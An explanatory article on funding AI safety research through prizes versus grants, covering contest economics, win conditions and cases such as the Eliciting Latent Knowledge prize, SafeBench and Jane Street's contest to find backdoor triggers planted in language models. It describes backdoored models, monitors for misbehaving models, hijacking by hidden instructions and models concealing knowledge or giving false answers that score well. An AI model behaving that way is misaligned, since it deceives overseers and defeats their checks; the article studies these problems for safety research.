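# Prize competitions and cooperative contests for safe AI research, and how they are governed

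## What a research prize is and how it differs from a grant

A research prize is money a sponsor pays for a result after someone achieves it. A grant is money a funder pays in advance so that a chosen person or team can do the work. Governments, companies and charities use both. Since 2017, sponsors have also offered prizes for research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

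Funders pay grants before the work is done and prizes only after it succeeds. If a grant project fails, the funder loses the money, whereas entrants who fail to win a prize lose their time and whatever they spent. Grant committees must also predict which applicants will succeed, while prize judges only have to recognise success, which is easier in much of science. It may not be easier in AI safety, because researchers disagree about what would count as a safe system and how anyone could check.

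### Kinds of prize and related ways of paying

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever reaches a stated goal. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) describes a well-known example, the $10 million that the XPRIZE Foundation offered in 1996 for a non-government team that could launch a reusable crewed craft into suborbital space. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, is a reward that judges give afterwards for work that was not done to meet a preset goal.

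*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) distinguishes "targeted" from "blue-sky" prizes by who first sees the need. A sponsor that already knows what it needs can announce a target. If the need becomes apparent only once somebody has had the idea, nobody can specify the target beforehand. Some prizes have features of both. In 2002 Google announced a reward in advance but didn't specify the problem, asking only for a program that did "something interesting" with a library of web pages. The winner worked out how to limit searches to a geographic area.

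Inducement prizes come in two main forms. In a first-past-the-post contest, the sponsor pays the first entrant to reach a fixed target, as with the XPRIZE flight. In a best-in-class contest, the sponsor pays for the best entry at a deadline, as in the design competition Florence held for its cathedral. Either way, the sponsor needs a win condition, which is a published rule for what an entry must do to earn the money. The rule can be looser in a best-in-class contest, but the judges then have more to decide. The sponsor pays, an administrator runs the contest, entrants compete and judges select the winners, though one organisation may fill several of these roles.

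An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a future product at a set price if it meets a specification. The usual example is the commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. *Prizes vs Patents*, an unsigned online summary that takes its figures from the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, puts the 2007 pledge by five countries and the Gates Foundation at $1.5 billion. Manufacturers agreed to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each in return for a share of the subsidy.

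Economists classify all these arrangements by what the money pays for. Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, uses "push" for mechanisms such as grants that subsidise research input, and "pull" for mechanisms such as prizes that reward research output. An advance market commitment is also pull funding.

Research funding often combines features of grants and prizes. The US National Institutes of Health pay researchers in advance and do not withhold money if they don't produce what they promised. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, point out that researchers still have a reason to deliver because future grants depend on earlier success, so each grant is partly a reward for the last project. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Patterns of Patronage*, describes a competitive grant as a small prize for thinking of a promising topic, combined with a larger grant for working on it.

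### From the Longitude reward to the present

In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward for a method of finding longitude at sea to a given accuracy. Historians dispute whether anyone properly won it, but the reward has become the standard example of an inducement prize.

Prizes were a common way to pay for science in the eighteenth century. A learned society typically named a topic and a deadline and rewarded the best contribution. Hanson drew on the historian James McClellan's survey of 135 scientific societies from that century, of which 45 gave prizes of some kind and only five employed salaried researchers.

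Grants spread in the nineteenth century along with state funding. The Royal Society began to manage British government grants in 1849, and the Berlin Academy managed Prussian ones later in the century. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, fear of German research led the English and French governments to spend much more. By the early twentieth century, prizes had fallen out of favour. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* attributes this largely to the patent system and the rise of research grants.

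The revival of research prizes dates from the 1990s. In 1999, after the XPRIZE announcement, Congress gave the US military research agency DARPA the power to award prizes, and in 2010 it extended that power to all federal agencies. The European Commission ran 24 inducement prizes between 2012 and 2019. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, who chaired the National Academies workshop, credited the internet with making contests cheaper to run. He added that the US government still uses contests rarely compared with grants and contracts.

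### Hanson's account of why grants displaced prizes

Historians of science have mostly explained the change from prizes to grants by saying that grants work better. Their stronger arguments concern risk and money. Equipment was becoming too expensive for professional scientists to pay for themselves, and prize money arrives too late to help. It is also hard to define the desired result in advance, and a grant leaves the researcher free to change direction.

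Hanson accepts that these advantages are real but doubts that they explain the outcome. He attributes it instead to who handled the money. Patrons relied on the leaders of scientific societies to run their awards. Prize competitions limited those leaders' discretion because entries were anonymous, judges could not win, and the question was public. Grants removed most of these limits, so the leaders could choose people they knew and pay them repeatedly, with little accountability.

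He describes how the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science announced a plan for prize competitions in 1831. The association's leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. In another of his cases, Baron Montyon left money in France in 1820 for two large annual prizes, one for making an industrial process healthier and one for improving medicine or surgery. The Paris Academy of Sciences got royal permission to depart from the will and spent the money on its journal, retrospective awards and grants, which it still called "prizes" to avoid legal challenges.

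Hanson tested the idea on McClellan's societies. He counted prizes and medals as paying for results, and salaries, pensions and expeditions as paying for effort. He found that 32 societies paid only for results, 5 only for effort, 15 for both and 83 for neither. All 5 that paid only for effort had support from a government above the local level.

He next fitted a statistical model to the 91 societies for which McClellan had estimated the share of activity that was scientific. He used it to calculate how a society would pay if, like a modern funding body, it had a purely scientific purpose and one patron, a national or provincial government without a single ruler. If such a society paid for results or effort, there was an 83% chance that it paid only for effort. With one private patron instead, the chance was 4.5%. The type of patron mattered more to the rise of grants than how scientific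 the society was.

This evidence is only suggestive. Just five societies paid for effort alone, and the separate effect of having no single ruler was not statistically significant at the usual level. McClellan did not distinguish prize competitions from retrospective awards, so the data cannot show what happened to inducement prizes in particular. The model also assumes that patrons shaped the form of payment, but a society that paid salaries might instead have attracted a different kind of patron. Hanson allows that grants could be the better institution and that such governments chose them for good reasons. He concludes only that the decline of prizes is weak evidence that they failed.

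### What the funder knows and what the researcher knows

If history does not settle the choice, a funder needs some other way to make it. Brian Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts, and Gallini and Scotchmer credit him with the first formal treatment of how the choice should depend on who holds which information. (A contract here means paying a chosen researcher to do the work, so it covers grants.)

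Each tool asks the funder to know something different.

- With a patent, the government need not know what an invention is worth or what it costs. Inventors judge that for themselves and the market punishes them if they are wrong. The price is a temporary monopoly, which keeps out some people who would have benefited.
- With a prize, the sponsor can make the result free to everyone. But it must know roughly what the result is worth in order to set the sum. If the sum is too low nobody tries, and if it is too high many teams spend money on the same work.
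- With a contract, the funder can avoid that duplication. It must know whom to hire and what the work should cost, and the researcher usually knows both better than the funder does.

Gallini and Scotchmer note that patents would not be the best choice if everyone knew the costs and value of every project. A public sponsor could then pick the most valuable projects, pay on delivery out of general taxation, and avoid the monopoly that a patent creates. Arguments for any other arrangement therefore assume that someone lacks some of this information.

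A team that cares only about money will enter a prize competition if the expected reward covers its cost. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and no rival is trying, the prize must be at least *c* divided by *p*. For an attempt that costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success, the prize must be at least $500,000. Maurer and Scotchmer make the same point about medicines. If fewer than one development effort in five succeeds, the reward for a success must be at least five times the average cost of an effort, because it has to cover the failures too.

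The sponsor does not need to know each team's *c* or *p*. Each team makes its own estimate, and those with low costs or a promising method enter. Suppose one team would need a prize of $300,000 to make the attempt worthwhile and another would need $2 million. A grant committee that cannot tell them apart may fund the wrong one. A $500,000 prize attracts only the team with the better prospects, even if the sponsor has never heard of it. Each extra entrant complicates this by lowering the others' chance of being paid.

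By the usual rule, a prize suits a problem where the goal is clear, the path to it is unknown and nobody can predict who will find it. Without a clear goal, the sponsor can't define what counts as winning or set the prize amount. If the path is known, it is simpler to commission the work, and if the likely winner is known, the sponsor may as well fund that person directly. Using principal-agent analysis (the economics of paying someone whose effort is hard to observe), Hanson adds that entrants must be able to bear the risk and find the money to start.

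People with different interests tend to agree on when to use a prize. Challenge Works, which designs and runs prizes for a living, recommends them when the goal is clear but the route is uncertain, and cites Wright's view that routine work likely to succeed belongs under a contract. Jason Crusan, speaking at the National Academies workshop about his experience at NASA, preferred fixed-price contracts when the agency could specify deliverables and dates, and prizes when it could state a specific problem and there might be private demand for the answer.

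Maurer and Scotchmer object that models like Wright's treat the possible lines of research as common knowledge, when a good idea may occur to only one person. This strengthens the case for some kind of open call, though not necessarily for a prize with a fixed target. The chapter *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), however, argues that grants are likely to be the most effective of these tools for early-stage research, which includes much of AI safety.

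### Applying this to AI safety

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A system can be highly capable and still misaligned, for instance if it learns to give false answers that score well in training.

A funder has several reasons to want outsiders to work on AI safety. Nobody knows which approach will succeed, and it may come from mathematics, economics or cognitive science rather than from an AI company. Developers also have a commercial interest in finding their own systems safe. A published safety method is also a public good. Rival developers can copy it at little cost, so whoever pays for it captures only part of the benefit and will tend to spend too little.

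These reasons favour paying outsiders, which a funder can also do with grants. Before launching a prize, Nesta Challenges, a British prize organisation, asks whether the goal is clear, whether newcomers would help and whether solutions will be commercially viable afterwards. Alignment easily meets the test on newcomers, but it is doubtful whether its goal is clear enough or its solutions would be commercially viable.

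The largest sums have gone to grants. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the international fund of that name awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, or very roughly £450,000 each. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Its backers include governments, charities and AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The project can also give researchers computing resources for experiments that universities could not normally afford. A prize would come too late to help with those experiments. A government-led fund that pays in advance also fits Hanson's pattern, though a single case is weak evidence.

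Most AI safety prizes have offered tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The purses in this selection from 2017 to 2025 total about $1.5 million, excluding the one that its sponsor withdrew.

| Year | Prize | Sponsor | Purse | What was rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | AI Alignment Prize (first round) | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | $15,000 | Published work on alignment |
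| 2018 | Solving the AI Race | GoodAI | $15,000 | Proposals for avoiding a dangerous race to build advanced AI |
| 2022 | Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize | Alignment Research Center | $274,000 (paid) | Methods for getting an AI system to report what it knows |
| 2022–23 | Inverse Scaling Prize | Future Fund (at launch) | Up to $250,000 | Tasks on which larger language models do worse |
| 2022 | Future Fund Worldview Prize | Future Fund | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize (withdrawn) | Arguments that would change the fund's forecasts about AI |
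| 2023 | AI Worldviews Contest | Open Philanthropy | $225,000 | Essays on the timing and risks of advanced AI |
| 2024–25 | SafeBench | Center for AI Safety, with Schmidt Sciences | $250,000 | New benchmarks for AI safety |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-20b Red-Teaming Challenge | OpenAI | $500,000 | Previously unreported flaws in an openly released model |

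## Choosing the problem and defining what counts as winning

A prize works best when a solution is much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but anyone can multiply them together to confirm the answer. Oscar Delaney's essay *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) gives mathematical proof as a field where this is true. It is not true of policy research, because deciding whether a policy idea is good can be harder than thinking of it.

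Checking matters because a prize attracts many entries and most of them fail. Suppose 200 teams enter, two have a real solution, and the judges wrongly accept 5% of the others. The judges will accept about ten wrong entries along with the two right ones. If checking an entry takes as much work as producing it, the sponsor also has to pay for that work 200 times.

### From a vague aim to a win condition

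Sponsors usually start with an aim, such as making AI systems honest, that no judge could apply. To turn it into a win condition, a sponsor has to settle:

- the target, which is the specific result it wants;
- the test, which is how it will look for that result;
- the threshold, which is how well an entry must do;
- the exclusions, which are the ways of passing that do not count.

The K Prize tests AI programming ability. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski (2025) promised $1 million for the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a coding benchmark. Closed systems cannot win this money, however well they score. The organisers collected the test problems only after the submission deadline, so no entrant could have trained a system on them. In the first round, 616 teams entered.

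Safety goals are harder to put in this form. Delaney sketches a prize in AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that flags malicious actions by a stronger model, which researchers had trained to misbehave. The sponsor would set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget.

This is close to a usable rule, but it needs a limit on false alarms. If 10 actions in 10,000 are malicious, a supervisor that flags every action catches all ten but is useless. Even a supervisor limited to flagging 1% of harmless actions could raise about 100 false alarms for every ten malicious actions. The sponsor would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

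Loopholes like this are an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for. Delaney warns that a large prize with a badly written win condition will produce this problem. A panel of experts can reject an entry that passes on a technicality, but entrants may then work out what impresses the panel and aim for that.

Sponsors cannot simply rewrite the rules whenever they find a loophole. Challenge Works says that rigid rules leave no room to respond to unexpected discoveries, but frequent changes make the contest look arbitrary and may drive entrants away. It is better to find loopholes before launch by having people try to cheat the test.

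### Effort that the test does not measure

Entrants have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out, even when nobody cheats. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) uses an economic model of this incentive to explain why sponsors of large technology prizes usually let the winner keep the patent, although standard theory treats patents and prizes as alternatives.

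In the model, innovation takes several kinds of effort. The sponsor can measure some results and write them into the rules, but others, such as ease of manufacture or appeal to users, are too hard to measure or specify. A team competing only for cash puts its effort into the measured part, since nothing else affects whether it wins. A patent holder also cares about the other qualities because customers will pay for them, but it puts too little effort into the measured target because its profits are only a fraction of the invention's value to society. Offering both the cash and the patent can correct both problems.

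In an example with invented figures, a prize competition requires a water filter to remove 99.99% of bacteria but does not specify how long it must last. Passing the test costs a team $400,000, and making the filter durable costs another $300,000. A fragile filter that passes is worth $1 million to society, and a durable one is worth $3 million. A patent lets the team keep a fifth of that value, which is $200,000 for the fragile filter or $600,000 for the durable one. The prize is $600,000.

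| What the team can earn | Profit if it only passes the test | Profit if it also makes the filter durable | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent only | –$200,000 | –$100,000 | Stays out |
| Prize only | $200,000 | –$100,000 | Builds a fragile filter |
| Prize and patent | $400,000 | $500,000 | Builds a durable filter |

A bigger prize would not make the filter more durable. If the sponsor raised it to $5 million but granted no patent, the team would still earn $300,000 more by leaving durability out. The patent works because durability adds $400,000 to the team's sales income and costs only $300,000. If the team could keep only a tenth of the value, durability would add only $200,000, and the team would build the fragile filter again.

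The example ignores monopoly pricing, which would make a patented filter less valuable to the public. Challenge Works interprets the model to mean that a sponsor should use a cash prize on its own when it can describe the whole solution precisely.

### What could replace the patent in AI safety

The hardest quality of a safety method to measure is often whether it will still work on stronger models. A sponsor can test a lie detector on today's systems but not on future ones, which may represent information differently or conceal it better.

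A patent is unlikely to fix this. Rivals can copy a published safety method, and a customer cannot easily tell whether it will still work in two years, so an inventor may be able to keep almost none of its value. The entrant is therefore in the same position as the team with a prize and no patent.

The most direct substitute is to hold back part of the money and pay it after a later test. Suppose that making a method robust to stronger models costs $300,000 and raises its chance of passing the later test from zero to one half. The deferred payment must be at least $600,000 for the team to break even on average. If the team could have doubled its money while waiting, the payment must be at least $1.2 million.

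Delaney thinks delay favours the funder, because philanthropists whose investments are growing fast could pay a given prize more cheaply later. A reader of his essay objected that this is true only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, entrants value £2 million next year no more than £1 million now.

Another reader proposed a "Rolling Hindsight" prize to reward whoever had done most to make things go well in each of the ten years from 2027. Ten successive juries, one a year, would look back on each year's contributions. Each jury would award $10 million, making $100 million for each year's contributions and $1 billion in total. An idea that impressed the first jury but failed two years later would earn little from the remaining eight.

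Deferred payment works only if someone can tell when a safety method has failed. If a stronger model learns to conceal what the method was meant to detect, a later jury may reward the method because it appears to work. If the first visible failure is a disaster, withholding a bonus will not undo the harm.

A sponsor could also test entries on a stronger model than any the entrants had used. This would partly measure whether a method keeps working as models improve, although a developer would have to provide the model, and the results would be weaker evidence about systems several generations ahead. Researchers may also try to avoid being known for a method that later failed, but they can build a career on a promising result well before anyone finds out whether it lasts.

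### Which safety problems suit a prize

Delaney assesses how well five areas of AI safety suit a prize. He does not rank them strictly, but he is most optimistic about compute verification, or checking what AI chips are being used for. One proposal is to modify data centres so that their chips can run AI models but not train them. Delaney suggests a prize for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality. He argues that such devices would clearly be useful and that engineers can specify them in detail.

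The second reason is weaker than it looks. A government relying on such a device would need it to resist a well-funded owner trying to defeat it. Cost and speed are easy to measure, but no test can show that nobody will ever find a way round the device. A prize would at least need a stage in which other teams were paid to break the prototypes. However, verification hardware could have buyers, so a purchase commitment might provide some of the market pressure that the patent provides in the model.

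Delaney ranks AI control between hardware and alignment by how easily and objectively judges could check a result, and he thinks a prize could plausibly reward strong benchmark scores. He thinks progress is easy to verify on some problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but he worries that the field moves so quickly that a prize tied to one approach could be out of date within a year. This concern is a good reason not to prescribe the method, but it doesn't apply to a prize that specifies a result and lets entrants choose how to reach it.

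He is pessimistic about alignment science and doubts that anyone could specify a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. He considers instead a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that alignment is solved. But he thinks one big prize at the end is probably a mistake, because progress is likely to come in many small steps. He also mentions annual prizes for the best paper, but suspects that judging them would be a poor use of experts' time.

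His doubt is hard to answer for the whole problem. A theorem about alignment would be easy to check, but judges would still have to decide whether its assumptions held for real systems. The doubt applies less clearly to narrow parts of the problem, where a sponsor may be able to say precisely what would count as a failure without being able to describe a success. A 2022 prize used this approach.

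Policy comes last, because the quality of a policy project is so subjective. Sponsors have still offered essay prizes on AI, some of them to find talent. In a reply to the version that Delaney posted on a discussion forum as OscarD (2026), a reader named Austin said he had become more doubtful of essay prizes but still thought prizes were very good at finding talented people. He mentioned an essay competition whose organisers, he believed, later hired the winner as an editor. A sponsor looking for talent can accept a loose win condition because it does not need the winning essay to be right.

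### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. The task is to train an AI system to report what it knows, even when people could not tell whether it was lying.

The Center's example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage would look normal, but the AI might have information showing that the diamond was gone. Researchers could train a second component, the "reporter", to answer questions about the vault, but they could mark its answers only in cases they understood themselves.

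At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in that training. One translates the AI's knowledge. The other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, so it is wrong whenever the footage is misleading. A solution had to be a training strategy that reliably produced the first kind.

The Center tested each proposal by trying to describe a counterexample, a possible situation in which the strategy would produce a reporter that answered simple questions wrongly even though the AI had the information to answer them correctly. The counterexample did not have to be likely or involve an existing model, so the test also applies to stronger systems that nobody can yet build.

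The Center received 197 proposals. It paid 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, and the Center could still describe counterexamples to the approaches it rewarded. It paid for ideas it found useful, so the standard for a prize was much lower than the standard for a solution. The Center reported that most submissions explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

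This partly answers Delaney. The Center did specify a narrow part of alignment well enough for outsiders to work on it and for judges to explain why a proposal failed. But a counterexample can only rule a proposal out. If a proposal had survived, this would have shown only that a small group of researchers could not think of a counterexample, which is much weaker than a proof. The standard might also be too strict, because a proposal with an exotic counterexample could still work well in practice.

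### SafeBench

SafeBench, a competition the Center for AI Safety ran in 2024 and 2025 with money from Schmidt Sciences, rewarded new benchmarks instead of solutions. Entries could cover robustness, monitoring, alignment or uses of AI for safety. The competition offered $250,000 in total, split into three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to use.

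The contest received nearly 100 entries. The three top prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can be hijacked by instructions hidden in the material they read; BackdoorLLM, a set of tests for hidden triggers in language models; and Cybench, which measures how well models do in professional-level hacking exercises.

A sponsor that pays for benchmarks doesn't have to define what a safe system is. A good benchmark can also become the test in a later prize. But a benchmark that looked informative at the deadline could lose its value once developers trained models to score well on it, and the judges had to forecast whether this would happen. A sponsor could reduce this risk by holding back part of the award until other researchers had used the benchmark for a year.

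### Jane Street's hidden triggers

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest that seemed to have an ideal win condition, because the organisers already knew the answers. They had trained backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs set off, into three large language models and a smaller warm-up model, and they asked entrants to find those inputs. Delaney cites the contest as an example of a suitable problem in interpretability and puts the prize money at $50,000.

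The three main models were altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download them or use an online service to send prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. One of the entrants, zxsimon, wrote in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers were "intentionally vague" about what counted as abnormal behaviour.

About 100 people entered. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant who writes as tushard, relays the results from Jane Street's update after the contest:

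| Model | Intended trigger | Hidden behaviour | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English | About 15 people |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, in "O" and "." characters | Works out the next state of the grid | Three people, in full |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody, in full |
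| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody, in full |

The warm-up trigger was broader than Jane Street intended. The model often produced the golden ratio when a prompt merely mentioned pi. An entrant who reported "questions about pi" as the trigger would have described the model's behaviour correctly but missed the official answer. The organisers knew what they had tried to teach the model when they planted the backdoor, but they still had to test what it had learned.

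Entrants also had trouble telling whether they had won. On 23 March, Adam Kruger claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) to have solved the warm-up and all three main models. His main test was to ask a model to write "I hate you" 100 times. Each model normally refused but complied when he added what he took to be its trigger. For model 1 this was the line "Current date: October 2025", and other months and years had no effect. Another forum user congratulated him on solving the whole challenge.

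Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, and Kruger publicly withdrew his claims. All of his triggers were wrong. He concluded that he had found these models' ordinary tendency to play along with a role. His analysis of model 1 had turned up many "O" and "." characters, but he had discarded them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

Other careful entrants had similar trouble. Zxsimon's team found strings of near-nonsense that made each main model repeat itself endlessly. The team ran the same search on the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no reliable triggers, which made the backdoors look real. But the team's answer for model 1 did not resemble the Game of Life. Tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the instructions made model 1 write less secure code, but later accepted that this was not the official trigger.

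Jane Street could have reduced the confusion by describing the kind of behaviour it had planted or by providing an automatic checker for guesses. Either would have made the contest less realistic, since someone inspecting a suspicious model does not know what the hidden behaviour looks like. One successful approach to model 1 compared its parameters with those of the original, but a real inspector of a newly trained model may have no clean original to compare it with. The contest is therefore better evidence about finding planted backdoors than about detecting misalignment that arises by accident.

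### When a safety prize rewards capability

An entrant can also win a prize with work that does little for safety. Many safety tests are easier for a more capable model. For example, a model that knows more facts will give fewer false answers, even if nobody has made it more honest. An entrant could win by making the model more capable, which developers already have strong commercial reasons to do. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by researchers including some at the Center for AI Safety, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the scores rose closely with it.

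Useful safety methods can have the same effect. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. The method also helped turn language models into commercial products. A solution to eliciting latent knowledge would make AI systems more useful as well as more honest, and critics worry that this could speed up the development of systems that nobody can yet control.

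A sponsor can limit the problem through the win condition. It can give every entrant the same fixed model, so that nobody wins by bringing a better one. It can also compare each result with what extra capability alone would have achieved. If a method raises a safety score from 60 to 75, but a larger model reaches 72 without it, only three of the 15 points are clearly due to the method. A rule could exclude entries that raise general test scores by more than a set amount, although this might rule out good work that also makes models more useful.

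Some supporters of safety research reply that a degree of spillover is acceptable, or even welcome, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on capability, so a prize of a few hundred thousand dollars is unlikely to speed them up much. This reply is reasonable for small prizes but less convincing for the billion-dollar prizes that Delaney and his readers discuss. It also does not address his separate concern that a prize can draw researchers away from more important safety work.

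SafeBench's question about how much good would come from progress on a benchmark has no single answer when the benchmark measures dangerous abilities. A developer can use Cybench to learn that a model needs stronger safeguards, but someone building a hacking tool could use the same exercises to improve the tool. A high score on such a benchmark is a warning, so a sponsor that later used the benchmark in a prize would do better to reward accurate measurement or effective safeguards than the highest score.

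## The size of the prize money, how it is divided and how many people enter

Once a sponsor has a win condition, it must decide how much to offer, whether to divide the money and how many people to admit. These choices affect one another. A larger prize attracts more entrants, but each extra entrant lowers the others' chance of winning, so they may try less hard.

### How much each entrant spends

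Economists often start from a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of all entrants' total spending, including the value of their time. If one team spends $30,000 and its only rival spends $10,000, the first team has a three-in-four chance of winning.

As the survey *The theory of contests* sets out, an entrant that cares only about its average profit maximises its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs. If the prize is *V*, the entrant spends *x* and its rivals spend *R* between them, that profit is

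*V* × *x*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*.

It pays to spend another dollar as long as this adds more than a dollar to the entrant's expected winnings. The entrant therefore stops at the point where another dollar adds exactly a dollar:

*V* × *R*/(*x* + *R*)² = 1.

If there are *n* identical entrants, they all end up spending the same amount, so *R* = (*n* − 1)*x* and *x* + *R* = *nx*. Substituting these into the equation shows that each entrant spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and all of them together spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. For a prize of $100,000, the results are:

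| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

Ten entrants spend more in total than two, but each spends much less. This is bad for a sponsor that wants one excellent entry, because most of the spending goes into entries that lose. A bigger prize helps in this model because doubling it doubles what each entrant spends.

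In Tullock's model, the entrants' average total spending approaches the value of the prize but never reaches it. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* reports that total spending still sometimes exceeds the prize in a particular contest. If the biggest spender is certain to win, this happens about half the time. Where teams regularly spend more than the prize, they are probably overestimating their chances or also competing for something else, such as publicity or future customers.

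### How many chances the sponsor gets

Research also depends on luck and on who has the right idea. Suppose the quality of each entry is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. On average, *n* such numbers divide the range into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the expected quality of the best entry is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.67 for two entrants, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for 100.

The gain from extra entrants shrinks more slowly when most entries are useless and a few are outstanding. If each entrant has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, ten entrants have about a 10% chance of producing at least one, and 100 entrants have about a 63% chance. Alignment research may fit this pattern, since nobody knows which approach will work.

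Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, made an influential case for restricting entry. He considered a sponsor that cannot write an ordinary research contract, because it cannot observe the researchers' work and a court could not verify the result. The sponsor instead promises a fixed prize for the best innovation. Taylor concluded that the sponsor should limit the number of contestants, because each researcher makes less effort as that number rises. In some later models, the ideal number is two.

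In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) argue that Taylor's calculation left out a term. In their model, entrants pay for one attempt at a time and decide when a result is good enough to submit. When attempts are cheap but limited in number, an extra rival makes each entrant wait for a better result before submitting. Taylor's conclusion about effort still applies when attempts are expensive or there are many entrants.

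Ozdenoren and Erkurt also find that two entrants are best when the number of attempts is unlimited, but the advantage can be small. If the prize is $100,000 and each attempt costs $1,000, two entrants would each keep trying until they got a result in the top 2% of possible results, while ten would each settle for the top 10%. Either group would make about 100 attempts in total. On average, the winning result would be better than 99.3% of possible results with two entrants and 99.1% with ten.

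A contest's deadline limits the number of attempts. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that a larger field can then be better if a few results are far more valuable than the rest.

### Evidence from 9,661 software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested these ideas with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. TopCoder split the hundreds of programmers at each event into "rooms" of up to 20, and each programmer competed mainly against others in the same room. Every room in a division had the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and software scored the answers.

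Rooms varied in size, partly because some programmers signed up but didn't appear. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for differences in skill. They counted each problem in each room as one contest, for a total of 9,661 contests on 645 problems.

Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a typical score of about 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Competitors generally did worse in larger rooms, but each extra person gave the room another chance of an exceptional answer.

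Which effect was stronger depended on the problem. TopCoder recorded the areas of knowledge each problem drew on, such as geometry or graph theory, and about half the problems drew on only one.

| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra competitor | Change in best score per extra competitor |
|---|---|---|
| One area of knowledge | –8.1 | –5.5 |
| Several areas | –2.3 | +2.2 |

Problems that drew on a single area usually had a standard method. For one such problem, about building a bridge of playing cards over the edge of a table, 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. The researchers recommend open entry only when it is very uncertain how to solve the problem.

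Nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so the study does not show whether two entrants would do better than ten. Entrants also did not have to decide whether to spend a year or a large sum on an entry. The effect on average scores was similar in contests that offered no cash, so it was not only a response to a smaller chance of winning money.

The average also does not apply to every competitor. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, studied 755 software contests and found that most people did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

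Alignment problems rarely have a standard method and often draw on several fields, so this evidence favours open entry. However, TopCoder could score extra entries automatically, while an alignment sponsor may need experts to read each one. One compromise is to let anyone submit a short proposal and admit only the best to a longer, more expensive second stage.

### One prize or several

Dividing the money can weaken the incentive to win. In the Tullock model, two entrants competing for a single $100,000 prize spend $25,000 each. If the sponsor instead pays $70,000 to the winner and $30,000 to the loser, both are sure of $30,000 and compete only for the other $40,000. Each then spends $10,000.

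This happens because the last-placed entrant is paid. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, if last place earns nothing, the way the sponsor divides the purse among the higher places makes no difference. By contrast, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that a single prize produces the most total effort when luck has modest effects, but that sharing the money is better when luck can produce extreme results. If luck largely decides who comes first, extra effort does little to win the top prize but may still improve an entrant's position lower down.

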